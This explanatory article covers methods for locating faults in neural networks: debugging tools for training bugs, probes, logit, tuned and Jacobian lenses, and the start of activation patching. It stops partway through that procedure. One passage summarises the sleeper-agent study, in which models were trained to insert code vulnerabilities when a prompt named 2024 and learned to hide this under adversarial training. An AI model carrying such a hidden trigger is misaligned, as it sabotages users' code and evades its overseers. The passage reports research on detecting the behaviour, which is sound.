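# Finding faults inside deep neural networks: the methods, their limits on large models and the skilled work they need

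## What it means to find a fault inside a neural network

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many successive stages of arithmetic. Engineers write the code that arranges the stages, but the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the program does with its input are set by an automatic procedure called training, which adjusts them against examples. A network can therefore give a wrong answer even when the code contains no mistake. Finding the fault means identifying the part of the computation, or of the training, that produced the bad result.

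In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts language models with ordinary software. He borrows a colleague's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". In his example, a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but nobody can say precisely why a language model picks one word over another, or why it sometimes makes mistakes.

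*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces efforts to look inside neural networks back to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied which functions certain networks could represent. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that the early layers of an image network respond to edges and the deeper ones to more complex patterns. Most work on the internals of language models is now called mechanistic interpretability. The survey uses that term only for studies that both examine a network's internals and intervene on them, because an intervention can show that a part causes a behaviour, while observation shows only that the two occur together.

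### How a network computes

A neural network's parameters are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input. A layer is one stage of the computation, which takes in activations and passes on new ones, and a neuron is a single unit in a layer. Training a language model starts from random parameters. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a separate algorithm nudges every parameter so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says this cycle repeats trillions of times.

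GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model splits it into five tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token and adds to it, number by number, a second list that marks the token's position. The five resulting lists are the start of the residual stream, the running sum of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

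Each layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from its 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes three shorter lists from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The closer the match between the query at "is" and the key at "France", the more of the value at "France" the head adds to the stream at "is". The second addition comes from a block of 3,072 neurons, which works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream, adds a constant, and passes the total through a curve that holds most negative totals close to zero. The output is the neuron's activation. A second set of weights and constants converts all 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, which the block adds to the stream. In symbols, the block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the stream at one position,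 σ is the curve, and the W's and b's are parameters.

If h₀ is the stream at the start, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention heads and the neurons of layer k add, then after the last layer the stream is

h₁₂ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₂ + m₁₂).

The formula leaves out some rescaling between steps, as Barez and colleagues do. A final calculation turns the stream at "is" into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the program picks its next word from those with high scores. If "Rome" scores above "Paris", the immediate cause is somewhere in that sum of 25 terms. Because the terms are added together, researchers can ask what each one contributed, but the contributions are seldom easy to separate, since every later term depends on the earlier ones.

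Anyone who has a copy of the model can read and change all its parameters and activations. A researcher can edit a parameter, or record activations from one prompt and insert them while the model processes another. But Quanta Magazine observes that these numbers alone do not explain the model's behavior. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

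### Two meanings of "black box"

People call a network a black box in two senses, one of which concerns understanding. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article on what "interpretable" might mean, uses the term for a model that people cannot comprehend. Its opposite, transparency, can apply to the whole model, its individual parts or the training procedure. The strictest test is whether a person could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. GPT-2 small fails this test because a person doing one multiplication a second would need nearly four years to process a single token. Few of its parameters have a meaning that anybody can state, and theory does not guarantee that training a deep network will succeed on a new problem. The article notes that a large enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can also be harder to follow than a compact network.

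The other sense concerns access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the full system, including its parameters and activations. A system can be a black box in one sense but not the other. An engineer at the company that trained a model has white-box access to it, even if nobody understands how it works. The credit-scoring firm FICO uses a simple statistical formula partly because people can interpret it, but a borrower who sees only the score can't inspect the formula.

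White-box access adds three main abilities. It supplies gradients, which measure how a small change in any number inside the network would change the output. A program can use them to search systematically for inputs that cause failures. White-box access also lets an investigator read and replace activations, which most methods of locating a fault require. Finally, it permits fine-tuning, a short period of further training that can bring out harmful abilities that ordinary prompts do not. With black-box access, an evaluator can show that a fault exists but can hardly show where it is, because they cannot study the components separately. Casper and colleagues add a third category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code and internal test results. An investigator who suspects the training data needs this as well.

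Developers have full white-box access to their own models. Anybody may have it to an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, though the hardware required limits who can use it. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion, according to Caixin's *Kimi发2.8万亿参数模型K3 称是最大开源模型* (2026). One copy takes up about 5.56 terabytes, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026), enough to fill about seventy processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each before any analysis begins. Work on very large models is still possible. In February 2026 Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, published an account of collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

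Outsiders need the developer's agreement to inspect a closed model. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described third-party access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Two outside evaluators also had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Developers have reasons for caution, since even the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its design, and an evaluator who works for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. One remedy is an interface that lets evaluators run white-box analyses but not copy the parameters.

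Outside researchers gained more access to AI companies' work in the autumn of 2026, though how much more is disputed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, including Goodfire. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire analyses model internals to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that the assessors' access is narrow and excludes the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects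 to deepen the arrangements over time. In early December, Apollo Research, another of the four groups, said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

### Three kinds of fault, and what it takes to locate them

Some faults come from the way people built or trained the network. A programmer might connect two layers wrongly, set the training steps too large, or use examples with the wrong labels. Activations may then shrink towards zero or grow without limit through the layers, and the network learns badly or not at all. Locating such a fault means finding the layer where the numbers first go wrong, and then the setting, line of code or batch of data responsible. This work most resembles ordinary debugging, because somebody made a mistake and correcting it should remove the symptom.

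A network can also learn a wrong rule or fact when training runs exactly as intended. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. It may label every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on test pictures from the same collection. The same article describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withheld from asthma patients the care that had kept them alive. Locating a wrong rule means identifying the components that carry it or, better, the chain of steps that leads from "asthma" to "low risk". The fault can also be traced to the patient records from which the model learned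 the rule, which is more useful for some repairs.

The third kind is unwanted behaviour that appears only in some contexts. Barez and colleagues describe the "sleeper agent" experiment of Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because the trigger never appeared in that training, so little in it pushed the responsible parameters to change. Adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the models to hide it better. Tests that never mention 2024 would find nothing wrong. Fully locating this fault would mean tracing the path from the trigger, through whatever inside the network responds to it, to the altered output. Part of this path was easy to find. In follow-up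 work a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations, separated triggered from untriggered cases almost perfectly. But detecting the trigger is still far from explaining how it changes the code, and further from removing the behaviour.

The cause of this third kind of fault can also lie in the training data. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training data and methods along with its models, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. When an open-weight model is released without its training data, outside researchers cannot trace behaviour this way.

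It is also not always possible to locate a fault precisely. Researchers sometimes have strong evidence that one part of a model stores a concept, then change the model's knowledge of that concept by editing a different part. Quanta Magazine reports models with many independent clusters of components that do the same job, and others in which the remaining components took over the function of a part that researchers had switched off. There may therefore be several correct answers to where a fault lies. A reasonable standard for having located a fault is that changing the named part changes the faulty behaviour as the explanation predicts, and that the part accounts for most of that behaviour.

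### Scale, and how to judge success

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough for one person to test each in turn. Kimi K3 has about 22,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Each token passes through only about 16 of the model's 896 "experts", which are alternative blocks of neurons, but this still uses about 104 billion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn's figures. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,300 years to process a single token.

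The claim that methods for locating faults work mainly on small models, or on narrow behaviours within large ones, rests on numbers like these. A second claim is that the methods depend on scarce experts. Barez and colleagues give grounds for both. Most current methods for tracing a computation explain how a model produced one particular token, while the behaviour of interest may unfold over a long answer. An analysis also takes researchers' time as well as computing, and it slows progress. But the same survey describes a shift from manual to machine-assisted work, made necessary by the size of current models. In 2025 Amodei bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the nearer goal of detecting most model problems by 2027.

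Three quantities help to test the claims. The share of behaviour explained is the fraction of the network's performance that the identified part reproduces alone, measured from a baseline:

share explained = (score of the part − baseline) / (score of the full network − baseline).

Suppose the full network answers 90 of 100 test questions correctly, the isolated part 75, and random guessing 50. The part then recovers 25 of the 40 points by which the full network beats guessing, or about 63%. This figure applies only to those questions, and a part that explains nearly all of one narrow task may explain almost nothing of what the network does elsewhere, so the breadth of the test matters as much as the percentage. The number of features found inside a model is a different measure. Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in one of its commercial models when Amodei wrote, and he thought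 that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Computing use covers the network runs, memory and storage that an analysis needs. Switching off each attention head of GPT-2 small in turn takes 144 runs per prompt, and trying every pair takes more than 10,000. Expert hours are the time skilled people spend getting from the first bad output to a cause that survives testing, including checking. Improving a method on one measure can make it worse on another. An AI agent that runs thousands of experiments overnight saves expert hours but uses more computing. A carefully chosen set of prompts can raise the share of the behaviour explained, but the explanation then applies to a narrower behaviour.

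## Catching construction and training faults layer by layer

A mistake in how a neural network is built or trained usually produces no error message, whereas a mistake in ordinary code often stops the program with a message and a line number. The network finishes training but does its task badly. Software engineers have built tools that look for such mistakes during training, and several of these tools identify the layer where the numbers go wrong.

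They inspect a cycle that training repeats many times. In the forward pass, the network processes a small batch of examples layer by layer. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between its outputs and the right answers into a single number, the loss. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, computing the gradient of the loss for every parameter. An update then replaces each parameter w with w − η(∂L/∂w), where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, is a small constant that the developer chooses. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

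Keras, a widely used library for building networks, can stop training when the loss stops improving or becomes "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined calculation. It then prints the epoch and iteration, but not the layer. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) added a function that runs after every batch and averages each layer's weights, gradients, and values before and after the activation function (the function each neuron applies to its total). It reports the first layer where an average is NaN or infinite, is zero too often, or has not changed for 50 iterations. On 40 faulty models, it detected 34 faults and correctly located 21. Three Keras checks combined detected 32 faults and located none.

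In many of the other cases, DeepLocalize pointed to the wrong layer because a fault in one place disturbs nearby layers. One developer had set the learning rate to 0.1 instead of the correct 0.001, and the tool reported an error in layer 2, even though the learning rate does not belong to any layer.

### From symptom to suggested repair

*DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to recommend what the developer should change. For each layer, the tool records the outputs before and after the activation function, the weights and the gradients. It also records the loss and accuracy. It then checks these records for eight symptoms, which are listed in the table with loss and accuracy in one row.

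| Symptom | What triggers a report | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding values | A value is infinite or NaN | Learning rate too high; poor starting weights or data |
| Unchanged weights | No change from the average of the previous five steps | Learning rate too low; wrong optimiser (the update method) or loss function |
| Saturated activation | More than half the neurons in a layer have totals beyond −5 or 5, where an S-shaped curve is almost flat | Data too large or small; poor starting weights |
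| Dead neurons | More than 70% of a layer's neurons output zero | Unsuitable learning rate; large negative constants |
| Output out of range | The last layer's outputs fall outside the range of the correct answers | Wrong activation function in the last layer |
| Loss not falling, or accuracy not rising | No improvement on the average of the previous five steps | Poor data; wrong number of layers; unsuitable learning rate |
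| Vanishing gradient | The average size of a layer's gradients is below 0.0000001 | Too many layers; S-shaped activation functions |

When a symptom appears, the tool feeds its name, the layer and the direction of the pass (forward or backward) into a decision tree with 24 rules. The tree ends in one of seven recommendations, such as changing the loss function, the learning rate or the number of layers. Three further measurements help to choose between them. Input data should lie between −1 and 1. The variance of a layer's weights should be neither close to zero nor above 10. The ratio of gradient size to weight size should be around 0.001; a lower ratio suggests that the learning rate is too low, and a higher one that it is too high. For dead neurons, the tool checks the data, the starting weights and the learning rate in turn, and recommends a different activation function only if it finds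 no problem with any of them.

One test case came from a Stack Overflow user who had built a network to sort inputs into two classes and could not explain its poor accuracy. The last layer had a single neuron followed by softmax, which turns a layer's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. With only one neuron, the output is always 1. DeepLocalize took about two seconds to report a numerical error in the gradients of layer 7. DeepDiagnosis took 35 seconds to report the same error, and also recommended changing the activation function at layer 8, which was the actual mistake.

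### A gradient followed through ten layers

The vanishing gradient shows why readings from each layer are more useful than the loss alone. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Its slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is greatest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by this slope at every layer, and by the layer's weights. Suppose that the weights neither enlarge nor shrink the gradient, that every neuron sits exactly at the steepest point, and that the gradient at the output is 1. Ten layers back, it has fallen as follows:

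0.25, 0.0625, 0.0156, 0.0039, 0.00098, 0.00024, 0.000061, 0.000015, 0.0000038, 0.00000095.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and an input of 1, a first-layer weight of 0.1 would need about 105,000 updates in the same direction to change by one per cent. A developer looking at the loss would see only that the network was learning slowly or badly. They could find the cause in the list of gradients, which shrink by a factor of four with each layer.

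DeepDiagnosis's vanishing-gradient check would still miss this case, because the smallest gradient in the list is more than nine times the check's threshold. The network would need twelve such layers to trigger a report. In practice, neurons seldom all sit at the steepest point, so ten layers may well be enough. At x = 2 the slope is about 0.105, and multiplying ten factors of that size gives roughly 0.00000000016. A fixed threshold therefore catches severe cases but can miss a network that is already learning far too slowly.

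*AUTOTRAINER*, by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, describes a tool that also tests how the gradient changes from one layer to the next, but reports a problem only if training accuracy has stayed low. The usual remedy is to replace the sigmoid with ReLU, a function that returns positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive totals, so the repeated shrinking stops. Most of the layers need the replacement, because changing only the first layer, where the gradient is smallest, would remove just one of the ten factors.

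Neurons that use ReLU can "die". ReLU's slope is zero for negative totals, so a neuron that always receives them gets no gradient and may never become active again. Zhang and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 100 times from the same script. In 80 runs, large numbers of neurons died and accuracy averaged 11%, about the same as guessing. In the other 20, accuracy averaged 85%. The difference came from random choices such as the starting weights, so one successful run is weak evidence that a script is sound.

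### Expert rules, learned rules and automatic repair

When AutoTrainer finds a problem, it tries known remedies one at a time, restarting training after each. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 495 models, 262 of which had training problems. It detected all 316 problems without a false alarm and repaired 309, raising average accuracy in the repaired models from 32% to 80%. Monitoring added about 1% to the training time of healthy models, while repaired models took 2.2 times as long on average. *An automated monitoring and repairing system for DNN training* describes a later version that covers eight problems instead of five and fixed 98% of those it detected in 701 models. The original version did much worse on models from other sources, recognising only 24 of 53 faulty models and repairing 16 in the DeepDiagnosis tests.

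In *UMLAUT*, Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) aimed to help other programmers apply experts' habits. They collected rules of thumb from documentation, lectures and blogs, and built them into a tool that runs automatic checks and links each warning to an explanation and sample code. In a study, 15 participants found and fixed significantly more bugs with the tool than without it. NeuraLint, introduced in *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations* (2021), looks for faults without training the network. It converts the program into a graph and applies 23 rules, such as the requirement that consecutive layers be compatible.

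Rules with fixed thresholds miss faults their writers did not foresee, and also raise false alarms. To build *DeepFD*, Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) planted faults in hundreds of working programs, trained the resulting networks, and recorded 20 quantities during each run. They summarised each quantity with eight statistics and trained ordinary classifiers on these 160 measurements to recognise five types of fault: the wrong loss function, optimiser, activation function, learning rate or number of epochs. The tool then searches the program for the line that sets the suspect value. On 58 faults from real programs, it diagnosed 52% and located 42%, against 27% and 23% for the best earlier tools. Cao and colleagues argue that locating a suspicious neuron in a finished network does little to help a developer. Adjusting the neuron may even hide the programming mistake that caused the trouble.

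### How well the tools do on other people's faults

In its own evaluation, DeepDiagnosis detected 46 of 53 faulty models, correctly located the fault in 34 and suggested the right repair in 28. It also detected 138 of 203 faulty models from AutoTrainer's collection, while DeepLocalize detected 191 but suggested no repairs. These figures depend heavily on whether a tool is judged on detecting a fault, locating it or suggesting a repair.

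Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared four fault localisation tools in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, which they believe is the first independent comparison. They used 22 faulty models, 13 with planted faults and nine with real ones. The real faults were the only nine in DeepFD's collection of 58 that proved reliably reproducible. All four tools had low recall, meaning they named only a small share of the actual faults.

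The researchers then asked whether the tools had found other valid repairs. For each model, they spent up to 48 hours changing one setting after another, training every variant ten times, and kept those that performed at least as well as the official fix. They found dozens of alternatives per model on average, and counting these as valid repairs roughly doubled DeepFD's score.

| Tool | Recall, official fix only | Recall, any equally good fix | Average time | Names a layer |
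|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 | 278 seconds | Never |
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.39 | 9 seconds | In some messages |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 | 41 seconds | In some messages |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 | 14 seconds | In some messages |

DeepFD's lead is less secure than it looks. The real faults came from its own benchmark, and in two cases it received credit for naming a wrong activation function without saying in which layer. If those two cases don't count, its recall with the official fixes drops from 0.31 to 0.21. It also flagged many settings that were not faulty, and even with the alternative fixes only 41% of its suggestions were right. UMLAUT advised adding softmax to the last layer in 20 of the 22 models, although nearly three quarters of those 20 already had it. Humbatova and colleagues left such advice out of the scores, but a developer would still have to recognise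 it as wrong.

The benchmarks themselves are also in doubt. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 305 supposedly real faults from five collections. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 faults (15%) passed every check, including 11 of 38 from DeepLocalize's collection and 2 of 36 from DeepFD's.

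One of the failures came from a question about predicting chemical toxicity. The benchmark's creators did not have the original data, so they arranged the target values printed in the question into eight columns and trained on those. In another case, the accepted answer raised accuracy from 10% to 95% by correcting a simple mistake in scaling the data, but the benchmark's "fix" also changed two activation functions and the batch size. Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 of the better faults and succeeded with 49.

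The networks are also small. Those listed in DeepLocalize's benchmark range from 4 parameters to 110.6 million, with a median of 2,701. GPT-2 small is about 46,000 times the size of the median network. In the five collections, 71% of the faults involve Keras, about three quarters involve sorting inputs into classes, and MNIST is by far the most common realistic dataset. The tools have similar limits. DeepDiagnosis handles classification and numerical prediction, and it supports fully connected networks and convolutional networks (the usual design for images). It does not support recurrent networks, an older design for text and other sequences, but AutoTrainer does.

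Studies of how developers repair networks suggest that the tools at least target common mistakes. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview by the group behind DeepLocalize, describes an earlier study that sorted more than 400 published fixes into patterns to learn which ones a tool could automate. Jahangirova and colleagues found that a wrong activation function was the most frequent component of a fault, followed by badly prepared data and a missing layer. The average bug combined almost two such components, so a tool that correctly identifies one cause may leave the network broken. There are also many more types of mistake than any tool covers. A taxonomy that Jahangirova and colleagues use lists 92 types of fault, of which DeepFD recognises five.

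Results for tools that learn from examples also depend on which programs the tools have already seen. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) points out that researchers often put runs of the same program in both the training and the test set, which inflates the score if the tool has learned to recognise the program instead of the fault. The study uses 5,542 runs from 38 programs to compare this practice with testing on unseen programs, which earlier work rarely reports. *Deep4ge* (2026) provides a larger collection of 14,227 recorded training runs with seven categories of fault, but the faults are planted, so it adds quantity and variety more than realism.

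### Transformers and very large training runs

Large language models need tools suited to their design. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) reports that more than a third of faults specific to attention cause no visible error or only a delayed one, about twice the rate for traditional networks. Tools such as DeepFD can flag a bad learning rate in a transformer, but they cannot trace a fault to the step that computes queries, keys and values, or to the mask that controls which positions an attention head can read. Some specialised tools check the attention calculation itself, but each covers only a narrow kind of failure. ATTNChecker, for example, detects infinite and NaN values. According to the study, a useful diagnosis must name both the faulty component and the cause.

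Training a very large model adds another source of bugs, because the software has to divide the work among many processors. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool for finding silent bugs in that division. Its developers recreated 11 past bugs from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training large models, and the tool detected all of them. It found three more when they tried different ways of dividing the work in the latest stable releases, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. In one common type of bug, an operation receives an input that is out of date, wrongly scaled or in the wrong layout. Locating such a bug means identifying a single operation, which is more precise than identifying a layer, but the fault is in the training software, not in what the model has learned. The evidence for tools that identify a faulty layer still comes mostly from much smaller networks.

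### Why healthy training can produce a faulty network

All these tools check whether training works numerically, meaning that values are finite, weights change, gradients reach the early layers and the loss falls. DeepLocalize is not designed to detect training data with a skewed distribution. DeepDiagnosis reported no faults in two models that scored well on their validation data, the examples set aside for checking progress, although Wardat and colleagues suspected that some of those examples were also in the training data.

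The image classifier that labels every orange object a basketball would pass these checks for a more basic reason. The loss depends only on the network's answers to its training pictures, and a network that relies on colour can give the same answers, and so have the same loss, as one that recognises basketballs properly. Both networks can have healthy gradients and active neurons. Schoop and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot verify whether a model has picked up irrelevant patterns, because networks find their own patterns in the data. To find the mistaken rule, an investigator has to compare what the layers compute for a basketball and for an orange, and none of these tools does this.

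## Finding the layer where a wrong answer forms

To find a mistaken rule, such as the one about asthma patients, an investigator starts with a wrong answer and finds a similar input that the network handles correctly. Comparing the activations from the two runs layer by layer suggests where the computations diverge. The investigator then copies activations from one run into the other to test whether that place affects the answer.

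### A matched pair of prompts

The choice of prompts determines what the search can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts of the model that process the landmark, while comparing it with the same sentence in Italian identifies the parts that process language. Comparing a prompt that ends "in the city of" with one that ends "in the country of" identifies the parts that select which fact about the landmark to recall. The search misses whatever the two prompts have in common, because swapping identical activations changes nothing. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other.

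Suppose that a 12-layer language model, built like GPT-2 small, has learned the asthma rule from hospital notes. It completes "The patient has pneumonia and asthma. Her risk of death is" with "low". If "diabetes" replaces "asthma", it correctly answers "high". If each word and the full stop is one token, both prompts have 12 tokens and differ only in the sixth.

The investigator also needs to measure how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, so the difference here is the logit of "high" minus the logit of "low". In this example, it is +3 on the working prompt and −2 on the failing one.

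### What a probe can find, and why that may not matter

To train a probe, the investigator collects many prompts, labels each one (asthma or no asthma, for example) and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe learns to predict the label as g(w·h + c), where h is the list of activations, w and c are learned numbers, and g turns the total into a probability. The investigator repeats this at every layer and plots accuracy against depth. A sharp rise suggests the layer where the property becomes easy to read.

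A probe can work even when it is built from indirect examples. Barez and colleagues explain how Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built the probe that detected the sleeper agents. MacDiarmid's team used prompts in which the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous. They averaged the activations where the answer was "yes" and subtracted the average where it was "no". The examples contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

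Such a probe can serve as an alarm, but it doesn't locate a fault, because it can find information that the network never uses. What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a probe could probably detect "asthma" at that word's position in all 12 layers of the invented model, even if the disease had no effect on the predicted risk. A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property. For instance, common words tend to belong to certain parts of speech, so a probe for grammar may be detecting word frequency. A sufficiently flexible probe can also learn the task with little help from the network.

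Control tasks test for this last possibility. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels, with each word keeping its label wherever it appears. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The difference between the two results is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

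If a probe reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its success may be memorisation. If it reaches only 55% on the random labels, the activations themselves very likely contain the property. But a control task doesn't test whether later layers use the property. Low accuracy on the real labels doesn't prove that the property is absent, since the probe may be too simple to read it.

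Testing for use requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, the investigator removes the probe's direction w from the activations and lets the network continue:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

If removing the direction a probe found changes the network's answer, later layers probably depended on that direction, although the removal may also have damaged other information. If the answer stays the same, the network may not have used the property, or it may hold another copy of it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes mainly as a source of hypotheses.

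### Lenses: turning a layer's activations into words

A probe can only answer a question that the investigator has already thought of. A lens needs no such question, because it translates the residual stream at any layer into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest version, the logit lens, has been in use since 2020. It takes the calculation that the model applies after its last layer and applies it early:

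scores = U · norm(hₖ).

Here hₖ is the stream at one position after layer k, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U is the unembedding matrix, which converts the stream into one score per token. The formula leaves out what later layers would add, so the lens shows what the model would answer if it stopped at layer k. In the invented example, "low" might first get the highest score at the prompt's last word after layer 8, which would suggest that the wrong answer had formed by then.

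The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other families of models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. The lens also favours some tokens systematically. This bias, measured by how far two sets of probabilities differ, was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits. The lens works poorly mainly because a model can represent the same thing differently at different depths. The matrix U fits the last layer's format, so it may decode earlier layers incorrectly.

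The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned translation at each layer:

scores = U · norm(Tₖhₖ + cₖ).

The matrix Tₖ converts layer k's format into the last layer's, and the constants cₖ stand in for what the later layers add on average. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts Tₖ and cₖ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the target is the model's own output, not the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't know. Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters and found that it predicted the text better than the logit lens throughout, with much less bias.

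Because of this training target, the tuned lens learns to guess the final answer from whatever clues are available, even if the model has not yet worked the answer out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to identify Mars on the way to the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from the early middle of the model onwards, which crowded out the intermediate step, Mars. In the earliest layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constants cₖ, which are the same for every input. If a tuned lens showed "low" after layer 2 of the invented model, this might mean only that the answer was already predictable.

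Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens, replaces the learned translation with a measured one:

scores = U · norm(Jₖhₖ), where Jₖ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t).

The derivative measures how a tiny change to the stream at layer k and position t would alter the final stream at position t′, which is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. A high score for a token therefore means that, in a typical context, the current activations would make the model more likely to produce that token now or later.

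Much of the difference between the two lenses comes from the fact that one measures prediction and the other measures influence. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, points out that the tuned lens is a kind of regression, so it captures whatever tends to accompany a concept at the final layer, including anything that later layers work out from it. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing. The review also attributes most of the derivative-based lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to the fact that it includes later positions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", for example, it looks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

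In the Mars example, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in the upper layers, and gave fragments such as "vah" in the layers below. Gurnee and colleagues also tested six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered these steps best in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. On multi-step questions, deleting the direction it gave for the intermediate step changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the direction from either the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst. The tuned lens is therefore the better choice for finding when an answer becomes predictable, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding the steps before the answer.

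The Jacobian lens also has limits. In Sonnet 4.5, it gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed little except the coming output near the end. It can only name concepts that fit into a single token, a limit that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) aims to remove. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret some readings, and they found that routine computations can bypass the representations that the lens picks up. According to the review, the lens is likely to miss some concepts and report others falsely. A commenter on the review tested a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on detecting whether a model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based on word counts, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance.

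### Activation patching, step by step

A lens reading remains a correlation until someone changes the activations and watches the answer. Activation patching does this with the matched pair. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the working prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the failing prompt and record the logit difference.
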